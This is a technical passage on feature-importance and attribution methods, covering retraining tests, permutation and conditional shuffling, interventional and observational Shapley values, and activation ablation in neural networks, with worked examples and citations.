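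Hooker and colleagues had tried keep-and-retrain and found that it barely separated the methods. According to Cai and colleagues, ROAR had only seemed more discriminating because the comparison mixed signed scores with squared ones, which avoid the sign issue. In their own tests they removed 90% of the pixels and averaged five runs. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, where the original network scored 94.43%:

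| Test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR (lower is better) | 63.34 | 74.05 | 84.16 | 79.54 |
| Keep and retrain (higher is better) | 63.34 | 72.58 | 83.45 | 83.86 |
| Keep and fine-tune all layers (higher is better) | 42.17 | 46.35 | 62.52 | 69.99 |
| Keep and fine-tune the last layer (higher is better) | 19.12 | 19.81 | 23.89 | 31.57 |

All three methods fail under ROAR and beat random in the other tests, with integrated gradients always first. In the first two rows, a network trained on the tenth of the pixels that SmoothGrad ranked lowest did slightly better than one trained on the tenth it ranked highest (84.16% against 83.45%), whereas a good ranking should produce the opposite result. Integrated gradients was the only method whose highest-ranked pixels gave the better result.

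Cai and colleagues argue that their tests work because integrated gradients consistently ranked first, as theory had led them to expect. This is somewhat circular, and the expectation failed on Swin-T, a transformer that classifies images. Keeping the top tenth of pixels and fine-tuning the last layer gave 9.92% for integrated gradients, barely above 8.01% for random pixels, while SmoothGrad reached 27.32%. They blame the attribution method and give a plausible reason. For the function (x1 − x2)², the output stays at zero along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both features score zero even though both affect the function.

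Keeping pixels also leaves the mask visible. An explanation could keep a top-left pixel for every cat and a bottom-right pixel for every dog, and a network trained on the results would classify them perfectly. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that some methods that learn to select features do encode the prediction in their selection. They judge explanations with a model trained on arbitrary subsets of the input, so it cannot learn a particular method's code. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, similarly fine-tune the explained model once on randomly masked inputs and use the result to compare all the methods, which also avoids a separate training run for each one.

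### Which question each test answers

The copied columns show how the tests differ. Suppose the network's hidden layer passes on only x1 and its last layer outputs it, so f = x1. One explanation correctly ranks X1 first, and another wrongly ranks X2 first. Blanking a column means replacing it with its mean. The last two columns of the table show the resulting increase in expected squared error.

| Test | Question | X1 ranked first | X2 ranked first |
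|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the top column, no retraining | Does this model predict worse without it? | 1 | 0 |
| ROAR | Would a new model predict worse without it? | 0 | 0 |
| Keep only the top column and retrain | Is it enough for a new model? | 0 | 0 |
| Keep only the top column and fine-tune the last layer | Is it enough for this model's hidden layer with a new last layer? | 0 | 1 |

Both explanations fail ROAR and pass keep-and-retrain, because a new model can use either column. Both would also eventually pass if all the layers were fine-tuned, since the hidden layer could learn to use X2. Fine-tuning only the last layer separates the correct explanation from the wrong one, but only because the frozen hidden layer doesn't pass on X2. If the hidden layer passed on both columns and the last layer gave X2 a weight of zero, fine-tuning could raise that weight, and the wrong explanation would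 pass. The last-layer test shows what information the frozen layers make available, which can be more than the original model used.

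## Shuffling a feature while the model stays fixed

A retrained network may work differently from the one an auditor wants to examine. Permutation importance instead keeps the model fixed and shuffles one column of the data. Breiman introduced it in *Random Forests* (2001) to study forests of decision trees, and analysts now use it on all kinds of models.

### How permutation importance works

To score feature j of a fixed model f, an analyst takes five steps:

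1. Compute the average loss of f on a set of held-out cases.
2. Shuffle column j among those cases, leaving the outcomes and all other columns in place.
3. Compute the average loss of f on the shuffled data.
4. Subtract the first loss from the second.
5. Repeat with new shuffles and average the results, because a single shuffle is partly luck.

The result, called permutation feature importance and written PFIⱼ, estimates how much f relies on feature j. Computing it requires extra predictions but no further training. Each tree in Breiman's forests trained on a random sample of the data, so he could shuffle the column among the cases a tree had not seen, without setting aside a separate test set.

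In one of Breiman's examples, a forest predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling one of the votes tripled the error, and a new forest trained on only that vote did about as well as one trained on all 16. In a diabetes data set, shuffling ranked variable 2 first, followed by variables 8 and 6. A forest trained on variable 2 alone had an error of 29.7%. Adding variable 8 reduced this only to 29.4%, but adding variable 6 reduced it to 26.4%.

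Breiman explained that variable 8 contains some of the same information as variable 2. If two variables are identical, a forest uses each about equally often, so shuffling either one raises the forest's error by the same amount, even though neither adds information once the other is available. The difference between reliance and data importance was therefore already clear in the paper that introduced the method.

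### The score for a linear model

The rule for linear models used in the earlier examples comes from a short derivation by Hooker and Mentch. Let β be the model's weight on feature j, and let e = y − f(x) be its error on a case. Replacing x with the value x′ from another case changes the error to e + β(x − x′), and squaring gives

(e + β(x − x′))² = e² + 2βe(x − x′) + β²(x − x′)²

The first term is the original loss. Fitting by least squares makes the errors average zero and leaves them uncorrelated with every feature, so the second term averages zero. In the third, the squared difference averages twice the feature's variance, as in the copied-column example. Therefore

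PFIⱼ = 2β² × (variance of feature j).

A feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so with a weight of 1 it scores 1/6 whatever the other columns contain.

The middle term cancels on the training data, but a small part of it can remain on new data. Suppose that Y depends only on X1, that X1 and X2 have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and that training on a limited sample has produced f = 0.9x1 + 0.1x2. Shuffling X2 then raises the expected loss by 0.02ρ. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, 2023) proves that such a remainder does not shrink as the number of test cases grows, so with enough of them X2 will pass a significance test for importance. The paper calls this a false positive. That is correct for a scientist studying Y, but an auditor would want to know that the model puts some weight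 on X2.

### Predictions where there was no data

Shuffling one of two correlated features creates combinations that are absent from the training data. Hooker and Mentch point out that if a medical model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) adds the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. The model has to extrapolate, or predict far from any training data, and its losses on these cases go into the importance score.

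Hooker and Mentch measured the effect in a simulation with known true weights, where the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features, X1 to X10, plus a little noise. X1 to X5 each had a weight of 1, and X6 to X10 had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All ten features were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and only X1 and X2 were correlated, with a correlation parameter of 0.9. They trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 observations.

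When the features were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them correctly. When X1 and X2 were correlated, linear models still ranked the features correctly, but forests and networks ranked X1 and X2 above the three other features with the same weight, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2. In another test with up to 5,000 observations, more data removed the error when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

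The way a tree makes predictions explains much of this. Suppose Y is X1 plus noise, X2 has no effect, and the two features are so closely correlated that all the data lies near the diagonal of a square. A tree cuts the square into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each. Shuffling might turn a case at (0.1, 0.1) into one at (0.1, 0.9), in an empty corner. The rectangle covering that corner must contain some training cases, and these tend to come from one end of the diagonal or the other. Some trees therefore predict about 0.1 and others about 0.9, so changing X2 moves the forest's prediction even though X2 has no effect on Y. Neural networks extrapolate differently. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on data like this and found that their predictions varied much more in the empty corners than along the diagonal.

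The problem is worse for some models than for others. When Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation, the forest's scores again exaggerated the importance of the correlated pair, but the network's scores stayed close to their values for independent features. The network explained 99% of the variance, so it may have learned something close to the true linear function, which extrapolates correctly.

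On real house prices from Boston the order was reversed. The forest was the least affected, and a linear regression with terms for every pair of features did worst. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the regression's squared error by about 220. Guessing the average price for every house would give an error of only 84, the variance of the prices. When Borgonovo and colleagues allowed only plausible replacement values, the increase fell to 0.72. A forest averages outcomes from its training data, so its predictions stay within their range, but a regression that multiplies features together has no such limit.

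### When behaviour on impossible inputs matters

Hooker and Mentch conclude that analysts should stop using the method when features are dependent. One can reply that the strange predictions are real, since f has a value at (0.1, 0.9), and if that value depends on X2, then f depends on X2. In the example above, the forest responds to X2 because some of its trees split on X2. The shuffled score exaggerates how much X2 matters to Y, but it still reflects what the forest does with the inputs it receives.

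This matters whenever the features might stop moving together. A sensor can fail, a clerk can enter the wrong value, or a company can start using the model on a different population. If a mistake scrambled the zoning column in the Boston data, the regression's typical error would rise from about $2,700 to about $15,000, for houses worth $22,500 on average. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) makes a similar point: when people may later control features separately, the model's response to each one matters, even if the features never varied separately in the training data.

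If the combinations will never occur, their effect on the score is irrelevant, and it is sometimes large. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a set of classifiers that were all at least 99.5% accurate on test data and differed only where there was almost no data. A method that, like shuffling, mixes feature values from different cases gave them substantially different importance scores. A developer could in principle use this to make a feature look less important without changing the decision for any realistic applicant.

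### Drawing plausible replacements

Conditional shuffling avoids impossible combinations by choosing a replacement for feature j that fits the other features of the same case. Strobl and colleagues proposed it for random forests in 2008, using the trees' own cut points to decide which cases could exchange values. Chamma and colleagues give a version that works with any model:

1. Train a second model to predict feature j from the other features.
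2. For each case, subtract the predicted value from the real one to get a residual.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the cases and add them to the predicted values.
4. Run the original model f on the result and measure the increase in loss.
5. Repeat with new shuffles and average.

For example, if the second model predicts from a person's height that they weigh 70 kg, and they actually weigh 76 kg, the residual is 6 kg. Shuffling might replace it with another person's residual of −3 kg, making the new weight 67 kg. Tall people stay fairly heavy because only the part of weight that height cannot predict gets shuffled.

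In the copied-column example, X2 predicts X1 perfectly, so every residual is zero and each replacement equals the original value. The predictions of f = x1 stay the same, and X1 scores 0 although it is the only feature the model uses. The score rises gradually as the copy becomes less exact. For f = x1 and two normally distributed features with variance 1 and correlation ρ, *LUCID* (Wang, Katta and colleagues, 2026) calculates a conditional score of 2(1 − ρ²), while ordinary shuffling gives 2 at any correlation. The table adds two models from the earlier examples.

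| Data | Model | Data importance of X1 | Shuffling | Conditional shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X1 + noise, X2 independent | f = x1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Y = X1 + noise, correlation 0.9 | f = x1 | 0.19 | 2 | 0.38 |
| Y = X1 + noise, X2 = X1 | f = x1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Y independent of X1, X2 = X1 | f = x1 − x2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Y = X1 + noise, X2 independent | f = 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first four rows, the conditional score is exactly twice the data importance. This holds under squared error whenever f is the best possible model. Such a model's errors are uncorrelated with anything computed from the features, so the increase in loss equals the average squared change in the prediction. When the other features are held fixed, the real value of feature j and its replacement are two independent draws from the same distribution, and so are the two predictions. The squared difference between the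 predictions is therefore, on average, twice their variance. This variance, averaged over all cases, is the data importance of j.

The procedure never retrains f, but for a good model it measures the same thing as LOCO, which compares f with a model retrained without the feature. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2026) proves that half the conditional score approaches the same value as LOCO as the amount of data grows. The paper also describes a variant that averages the model's predictions over m replacements before computing the loss. Its score approaches (1 + 1/m) times the data importance, so multiplying by m/(m + 1) corrects it.

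Conditional shuffling can even estimate data importance better than LOCO. LOCO's estimate is inaccurate when the two models it compares have different excess losses. With conditional shuffling, a useless feature gets a score near zero if either the replacement values are realistic or the model has learned to ignore the feature. In a linear setting with normally distributed features, Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that the bias in a useless feature's score shrinks as 1/n² for n training cases, compared with 1/n for LOCO.

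In the last row of the table, X1 is informative, but both kinds of shuffling give 0 because the model f = 3 ignores it. A feature gets a positive conditional score only if the model uses it and the other features do not fully determine it. Ewald and colleagues show that a non-zero conditional score always means that the feature is associated with Y given the other features, however poor the model is. A non-zero score from ordinary shuffling does not establish even that the feature is associated with Y, unless we assume that the feature is independent of the other features among cases with the same outcome.

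A conditional score of zero is much less informative for an auditor. If a lender's model uses an applicant's race directly, but the other columns together determine race, conditional shuffling gives race a score of zero. Borgonovo and colleagues note that under ordinary shuffling, the average squared change in the model's output is zero only if the output does not depend on the feature. An auditor who wants to rule out the use of a column should therefore start with ordinary shuffling and treat a high score as a reason to investigate.

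### Predicting bicycle rentals

Ewald and colleagues used records from a bicycle rental scheme to show how the choice of method affects a real analysis. They trained a random forest to predict daily rentals over 731 days from 12 features, including temperature, humidity, wind speed and season, and the model explained 90% of the variance in test data. Shuffling and LOCO both ranked temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 among the top six features, but in different orders.

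The right ranking depends on what the analyst wants to know. LOCO credits a feature only for what it adds to the others. Shuffling scores describe what this forest depends on, but a high score may mean only that the feature is related to other useful features, as Ewald and colleagues point out. A company deciding whether to keep paying for temperature data needs the LOCO ranking, while an engineer worried about a faulty thermometer needs the shuffling ranking.

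Hooker and Mentch found a sharper disagreement in the hourly version of the data, which has 14 features. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled it in the fixed forest but was quite unimportant when they trained a new forest on the shuffled column. They warn that an analyst choosing features by the fixed-forest ranking might keep temperature and discard the year, which could make later models worse.

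Wang and colleagues trained a model on 8,645 hourly records from 2011 and replaced temperature, humidity and season with plausible values, first one at a time and then together. During the day, and especially in the evening rush hour, the joint score was well above the sum of the three individual scores. Replacing only temperature and season produced a gap about as large. Each restricts the plausible values of the other, so neither can change much while the other stays fixed. Small individual scores are therefore not evidence that weather has little effect on rentals.

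### Recent methods for limiting extrapolation

*TRIP* (2025) proposes a statistical test for whether extrapolation has distorted permutation scores, so that an analyst can switch to conditional shuffling when it has. In the paper's simulations, correlated features had much higher ordinary scores than conditional ones, which the paper presents as a sign of inflation. That gap alone is weak evidence, because it can also appear when the model extrapolates perfectly. In the second row of the table, f = x1 is the true function, but the ordinary score is 2 and the conditional score is 0.38.

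Adding shuffled residuals can produce impossible values, such as a negative age. Borgonovo and colleagues keep the replacements within the range of the real data by converting each feature to its position on a standard normal curve, shuffling the residuals there, and converting the results back. If the features depend on each other in the way that variables in a multivariate normal distribution do, the altered data also has exactly the same distribution as the original.

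Wang and colleagues found a weakness in all methods that shuffle residuals across the whole data set. Suppose X1 averages zero at every value of X2, but its spread depends heavily on X2. Shuffling mixes large and small residuals, so some cases get values of X1 that are far too extreme for their value of X2. The average score can still be correct because the errors cancel, but the scores for individual cases are wrong. LUCID instead uses an ensemble of trees to estimate the whole distribution of a feature given the others. It had the best average rank of seven methods on five simulated problems, although simpler methods did better on two of them. It also requires a second model that is slow to fit.

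No sampler suits every data set. *xplainfi* (2026), a package for the statistical language R, offers several. One uses trees that handle mixtures of numbers and categories. Another, called adversarial random forests, is more flexible but takes more computation. Wang and colleagues found that adversarial random forests became much less accurate as they added up to 20 irrelevant features.

An analyst can also choose which relationships to preserve. Ewald and colleagues describe relative feature importance, in which the replacement values depend only on a chosen group of features. In the medical example, drawing a new pregnancy status from patients of the same sex would avoid creating records of pregnant men. Pregnancy's importance score would still include information that it shares with, say, the number of recent hospital visits. An empty group gives ordinary shuffling, and a group containing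 all the other features gives conditional shuffling.

Zhu and Apley object to conditional shuffling because it can underrate a feature that the model uses, which they consider as bad as extrapolating. They propose a measure meant to avoid both problems. It changes a feature in small steps, always starting near real cases, and records how much the model's output changes at each step. Adding up these changes along paths through the data gives a set of curves, and the variance of the curves is the score. For a linear model, the score is the feature's squared coefficient times its variance, which is half the ordinary permutation score, regardless of how the feature correlates with others. In their experiments, the measure's rankings agreed with those from ordinary shuffling when the model extrapolated well and were more reliable when it did not.

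Borgonovo and colleagues tested two simpler measures based on the same small steps. One gave inaccurate values that depended on the step size. In the ten-feature simulation, the other gave X1 and X2 the same importance as the three uncorrelated features with equal weights. This result is wrong when compared with the conditional scores they treat as the truth, but it is correct about reliance, because the true function gives all five features the same weight.

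When one column is an exact copy of another, any change to X1 alone, however small, produces a pair of values that never occurs in the data, so small steps still involve extrapolation. This does no harm for f = x1, because the same formula applies everywhere. But the training data does not determine how a forest or a neural network should respond to such a step, so their scores still depend on how the model extrapolates.

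## Dividing credit among correlated features

LOCO and shuffling test a feature while all the others stay available, so the score can depend heavily on whether another column contains the same information. Shapley values instead average what a feature adds to every possible set of other features, including the empty set. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way for a team to divide its joint earnings. Analysts now use them to explain individual predictions, often with the SHAP software package, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017.

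### The Shapley value

Let v(S) be the amount that a set S of players would earn without their teammates. Suppose the players join one at a time, and each claims the amount by which the earnings rise when they join. The claim depends on who is already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

φⱼ = average over all orders of [v(j and the players before j) − v(the players before j)]

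*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) lists four properties and notes that only this formula satisfies all four. The shares add up to the total gain. Two players who add the same amount to every set get equal shares, and a player who never adds anything gets nothing. If the gains from two games are added together, each player's share of the combined gain is the sum of their shares from the two games.

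To explain a prediction, analysts treat the features as the players and the model's output as the earnings. The shares add up to the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction. Unlike reliance and data importance, a Shapley value of this kind describes a single case, can be negative for a feature that lowers the output, and doesn't involve the actual outcome. To rank the features overall, analysts average the absolute values over many cases.

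The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, from 1,024 with 10 features to more than a billion with 30, so SHAP's general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, samples only some of them. A faster algorithm, TreeSHAP, works only on models made of decision trees.

### Two ways to leave a feature unknown

A team can play without one of its members, but a model needs a value for every feature. The analyst must therefore decide what v(S) means when the model knows only the features in S. There are two common choices:

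interventional v(S) = average output when the features in S keep their values and the rest come from randomly chosen cases

observational v(S) = average output over cases in which the features in S have these values

Suppose we know only that a person is eight years old. The interventional version combines this age with the incomes of random people, most of them adults, while the observational version uses the incomes of eight-year-olds. The two versions agree when the features are independent. For a linear model, the interventional value of feature j is its coefficient times (xⱼ − the feature's mean), however the features are correlated.

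In the copied-column example, suppose x1 and x2 are both 5. The model f = x1 predicts 5, which is 2 above its average of 3. Under the interventional version, v is 3 when neither feature is known, 5 when only X1 is known, 3 when only X2 is known, and 5 when both are known. Adding X1 raises v by 2 whether it comes before or after X2, so X1 gets all the credit. Under the observational version, knowing X2 reveals X1, so v is 5 when only X2 is known. The first feature added gets 2 and the other gets 0, so each gets 1 on average over the two orders. In general, the interventional version gives X1 all of x1 − 3 and X2 nothing, while the observational version gives each of them half.

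The table shows the same case under other models.

| Model | Prediction minus average | Interventional credit (X1, X2) | Observational credit (X1, X2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = x1 | 2 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| f = x2 | 2 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| f = ½x1 + ½x2 | 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| f = x1 − x2 | 0 | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

The first three models make the same predictions on real data, so their observational values are identical, and an auditor cannot use those values to tell which column the model reads. The effect weakens as X2 becomes a less exact copy of X1. If X1 and X2 are normally distributed with the same mean and variance and have correlation ρ, the observational credit of X2 under f = x1 is ½ρ(x2 − 3).

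### The case for each version

Lundberg and Lee defined their method with the observational version. Because this version is hard to compute, their software assumed that the features were independent, which in effect produced interventional values. Aas and colleagues saw this as an error that could make explanations "very wrong", and developed ways to estimate the observational values. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that Lundberg and Lee should have defined the method with the interventional values their software produced.

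Their main example is a copied feature like the one above, where the observational version gives credit to a feature the model doesn't use. This is consistent with the property that a player who adds nothing gets nothing, because that property concerns v, not f. X2 adds something to v because knowing its value reveals X1, even though changing X2 never changes f.

Janzing and colleagues also give a causal argument. They distinguish a real-world feature, such as a person's age, from the number entered into a program. Age and income may influence each other in the world, but changing the entered age doesn't change the entered income. To measure how the entered age affects the output, an analyst should therefore fix it and let the other inputs vary as they normally do. The analyst doesn't need to know what causes what outside the computer.

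Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that this procedure feeds the model impossible inputs, on which a complex model may behave arbitrarily. They tested this on simulated outliers. Each normal case had 20 noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five readings came from the opposite value. A tree-based detector found every outlier, so a good explanation should have given those five readings the most credit. Interventional values failed to do so for about a quarter of outliers when there was little noise and two-thirds when there was more. Observational values failed far less often.

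The reason is that splicing readings from different cases creates new outliers. As with shuffling, the scores describe how the detector behaves on such inputs, but they would not help an engineer find the five faulty readings.

Other experiments on both sides settle less, because each paper took the version it favoured as the truth and then found that version more accurate. Aas and colleagues measured error as the distance from the exact observational values. In a simulation with ten skewed features, their best method had an average error of 0.199, compared with 1.182 for Kernel SHAP. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and measured error against the interventional value, which is the coefficient times (xⱼ − mean).

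### Observational values and retraining

If a model outputs the true probability of Y given all the features, averaging its output over cases with the same values of S gives the true probability of Y given S. The best model trained only on S would output the same probability. Observational values for one very good model can therefore show the effect of retraining it on each subset of features, much as conditional shuffling can stand in for LOCO.

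Frye and colleagues checked this with survey data on drug use. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken each of ten other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on every subset of the ten features, 1,024 in all, and computed Shapley values from these forests' accuracies. These agreed with the original forest's observational Shapley values but not with its interventional ones.

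Shapley values can also divide up a reduction in loss, which makes them easier to compare with data importance. Covert and colleagues proposed one such method, SAGE. In the copied-column example, knowing either column or both reduces the expected squared error by 1, so the observational version of SAGE gives each column 0.5, while LOCO gives each column 0. The SAGE values are a better guide to which columns carry information about Y.

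### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and observational values depends on what the analyst wants to explain, because interventional values are "true to the model" and observational values are "true to the data". They illustrate this with three tests.

The first was the mortality model that never received body mass index. Body mass index therefore had an interventional value of zero, but its observational value was not zero. Adding it to the list of features being explained reduced the observational credit of the other features, although the model had not changed. Observational values thus depend on which features the analyst includes, even when the model never receives them.

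In the second test, a logistic regression predicted whether borrowers on a lending website would default. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to the population average, one after another. The predicted log odds of default (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment) fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

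This result follows mathematically from how logistic regression works. The log odds are a linear function of the features, so setting a feature to its average lowers them by exactly that feature's interventional value, and no other ranking could have lowered them faster. The test does confirm that interventional values are the right ones for answering an applicant's question about this model, provided that the applicant can change one feature without affecting the others, but paying off a credit card, for instance, may change several features at once.

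In the third test, the simulated drug response, the observational ranking found more of the causal genes. The researchers then replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model with a different penalty on its coefficients, and computed interventional values for it, which worked about as well. Estimating the quantities needed for the observational values took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the elastic net took seconds.

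This is because a lasso penalizes only the sum of the coefficients' absolute sizes, while an elastic net also penalizes the sum of their squares. If two identical columns share a total weight of 1, the sum of absolute sizes is 1 however they divide it, so the lasso penalty doesn't favor using both. The sum of squares is 1 if one column has all the weight and 0.5 if they share it equally, so the elastic net produces f = ½x1 + ½x2. For that model, the interventional version also gives each column half the credit. A scientist can spread credit by changing the model instead of the explanation, but an auditor has to explain the model already in use.

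### Looking for a hidden sensitive attribute

Chen and colleagues suggest that observational values could reveal whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its developers excluded. They add that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can also find columns that act as substitutes for that attribute.

Frye and colleagues offer some evidence for this use. They trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in its output when they switched the person's recorded sex. The new network was just as accurate as the original and made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. Its interventional value for sex was zero, but its observational value was close to that of the original network.

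An interventional value of zero can therefore give false reassurance, and it can also result from deliberate concealment. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* describes models that decide real cases using only a sensitive feature such as race, but behave differently on the spliced inputs used in the interventional calculation. The sensitive feature then gets no credit. Exact observational values would not be vulnerable because they use only inputs that can occur.

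However, the census experiment does not show that the second network inferred people's sex from other columns. Observational values depend only on a model's outputs for realistic inputs, so two networks with nearly identical outputs should have similar values regardless of how they work.

A non-zero observational value also does not show that a model uses the attribute itself. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and women in the data earn less than men on average. The observational value of sex is half the difference between the average prediction for the applicant's sex and the overall average, even though a man and a woman with the same income get the same prediction. An auditor could find the same disparity by comparing the two groups' average predictions. Neither the observational value nor this comparison shows whether income is a legitimate reason for the decision or a stand-in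 for sex.

A value of zero does not show that the model treats groups alike either. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State et al., 2023) gives an example in which X1 is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, the protected attribute is the square of X1, and the model is linear in X1. If the model is f = x1, the interventional value of the attribute is zero because the model does not use it. The observational value is also zero because the average output is 0 in both groups. Yet the outputs are −1 and 1 in one group and −2 and 2 in the other. If a lender approved everyone who scored above 1.5, it would approve half of the second group and nobody in the first. Explaining this yes-or-no decision instead of the score would give the attribute a non-zero observational value, so the result also depends on which output is explained.

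Mougan and colleagues propose training a second classifier to guess a person's group from the Shapley values of the other features. If it does better than chance, those features contribute differently to the model's scores in each group. This would detect the problem in their example, but a classifier trained on the scores alone could too. Shapley values can also reveal differences that cancel out in the total. For example, one group might score well on X1 and badly on X2 while the other does the reverse, though whether that difference is unfair is a moral question.

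### Estimating and reporting the values

Observational values require an estimate of how every set of features depends on every other set, and errors in that estimate affect the scores. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that shapr and xplainfi, two packages for estimating observational importance, do not provide confidence intervals with established guarantees. A small score for a sensitive attribute may therefore be hard to distinguish from zero.

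Correlation also makes rankings unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that some nearly determine others. The result extends to observational values when two features have equal causal effects. In the copied-column example, retraining could move all the weight from X1 to X2 and reverse the interventional ranking. The observational values are tied, so their order would depend on estimation error.

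One remedy is to group correlated features. If the groups are independent and the analyst treats each as a single player, the interventional and observational versions agree. Aas and colleagues tried a similar approach on a model that predicted mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank transactions. They sorted the features into 12 groups and added up the Shapley values within each. The groups were not fully independent, and the two versions still disagreed sharply. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under the observational version lowered it most under Kernel SHAP, the interventional version.

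Sometimes an outsider can see a model's predictions but cannot run it on new inputs. In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) trained a network on synthetic data sets to estimate Shapley values in this situation. The network performed about as well as methods that learned from two to ten of the model's real Shapley values. They describe its estimates as true to the data, because models with identical predictions can have different Shapley values. Such an estimate might help a rejected loan applicant guess which facts mattered, but it cannot establish whether the lender's model uses race.

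*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the definition of v(S) often the most consequential choice in a Shapley analysis. For tabular data, it recommends reporting interventional TreeSHAP values by default and discussing observational values when correlations between features are structural and meaningful. It also provides a ten-item checklist of what researchers should state, including which output they are explaining, how they define and group the features, which data supplies the replacement values, and which version of v(S) they use.

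A report should state which software option was used as well as the software's name. TreeSHAP offers an interventional option, now the default in recent releases, and an older one that weights each branch of a tree by its share of the training cases. The older option accounts for some of the correlation between features, but Frye and colleagues found that its results on the drug survey were closer to interventional values than to observational ones. The mortality test suggests adding to the checklist that anyone reporting observational values should list every feature that could receive credit, including those not given to the model.

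## Replacing an internal activation: zero, mean, resampled and optimal values

Shuffling a column tests what a model does with its inputs. Researchers can test a component inside a neural network in a similar way, by overwriting its activation while the network is running. The result depends heavily on the replacement value. Even for the simple model f = x1, two common choices give losses that differ by a factor of ten.

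### One ablation, step by step

A component can be a neuron, an attention head, an MLP, a whole layer or a direction in the residual stream. To ablate component A of a model M, a researcher takes five steps:

1. Run M on an input x and record the normal output, M(x).
2. Run M on x again until it has computed A(x), the component's activation.
3. Overwrite A(x) with a replacement value a.
4. Let the later components compute as usual from the altered value, with their weights unchanged. This gives a new output, M(x, a).
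5. Measure how far M(x, a) is from M(x), and average over many inputs.

Some researchers instead compare M(x, a) with the correct answer. The two comparisons can give different results, because removing a component that makes the model's predictions worse improves accuracy but still moves the output away from the original. In the small examples below, the outcome is the model's normal output plus independent noise, so both comparisons give the same number.

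There are five common ways to choose a:

| Replacement | Value of a | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What if the component added nothing? |
| Mean | the average of A over a set of inputs | What if it gave the same typical value every time? |
| Resample | A(x′), where x′ is a randomly drawn input | What if it gave a value belonging to another input? |
| Optimal | the constant with the lowest average loss | How well can the rest of this model do without its information? |
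| Counterfactual | A(π(x)), where π(x) is an edited copy of x | Does it carry the detail that the edit changed? |

The reference set is the set of inputs that supply a mean or a resampled value. Li and Janson (2024) introduced the optimal value in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. There is no general formula for the best constant, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, the same method used to train the network.

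Every attention head and MLP in a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so setting that output to zero is the same as deleting the component, as *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) points out. Setting the output to its mean is the same as replacing the component with a fixed bias term. The paper uses both methods to cut GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, down to the parts needed for a single task, removing up to 83% of its parameters. The loss under zero ablation is the relevant number for an engineer who plans to delete a head.

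### The copied column as an activation

Suppose a network's hidden activation is x1, with mean 3 and variance 1, and the output is that activation, so f = x1 as in the copied-column example. If a researcher replaces the activation with a constant a, the average squared change in the output is

1 + (3 − a)²

The 1 is the variance of x1, and the second term is the squared distance between the constant and the mean. Zero ablation therefore increases the loss by 1 + 9 = 10, and mean ablation increases it by 1. The best constant is the mean, 3, so optimal ablation also increases the loss by 1. Resample ablation increases it by 2, for the same reason that shuffling does.

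Nine tenths of the loss under zero ablation arises because the model now predicts 0 for outcomes that average 3, not because it loses information about individual cases. A network can shift an activation by a constant and undo the shift later without changing its predictions, but the shift changes the loss under zero ablation. If the network stored x1 + 7 and subtracted 7 in the next layer, that loss would be 101. If it stored x1 − 3 and added 3 later, the activation would average zero and the loss would be 1. The results for mean, resampled and optimal values would stay the same.

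Li and Janson show that the mean is the optimal constant when the rest of the model is linear and the loss is squared error. With nonlinear models, the four methods can disagree in almost any direction. In the table, h is an activation that equals −1 or 1 with equal probability. The last row shows the effect of ablating x1 in a model that outputs the larger of two identical, normally distributed features.

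| Model | Zero | Mean | Optimal | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| f = h² | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| f = max(x1, x2), X2 = X1 | almost 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

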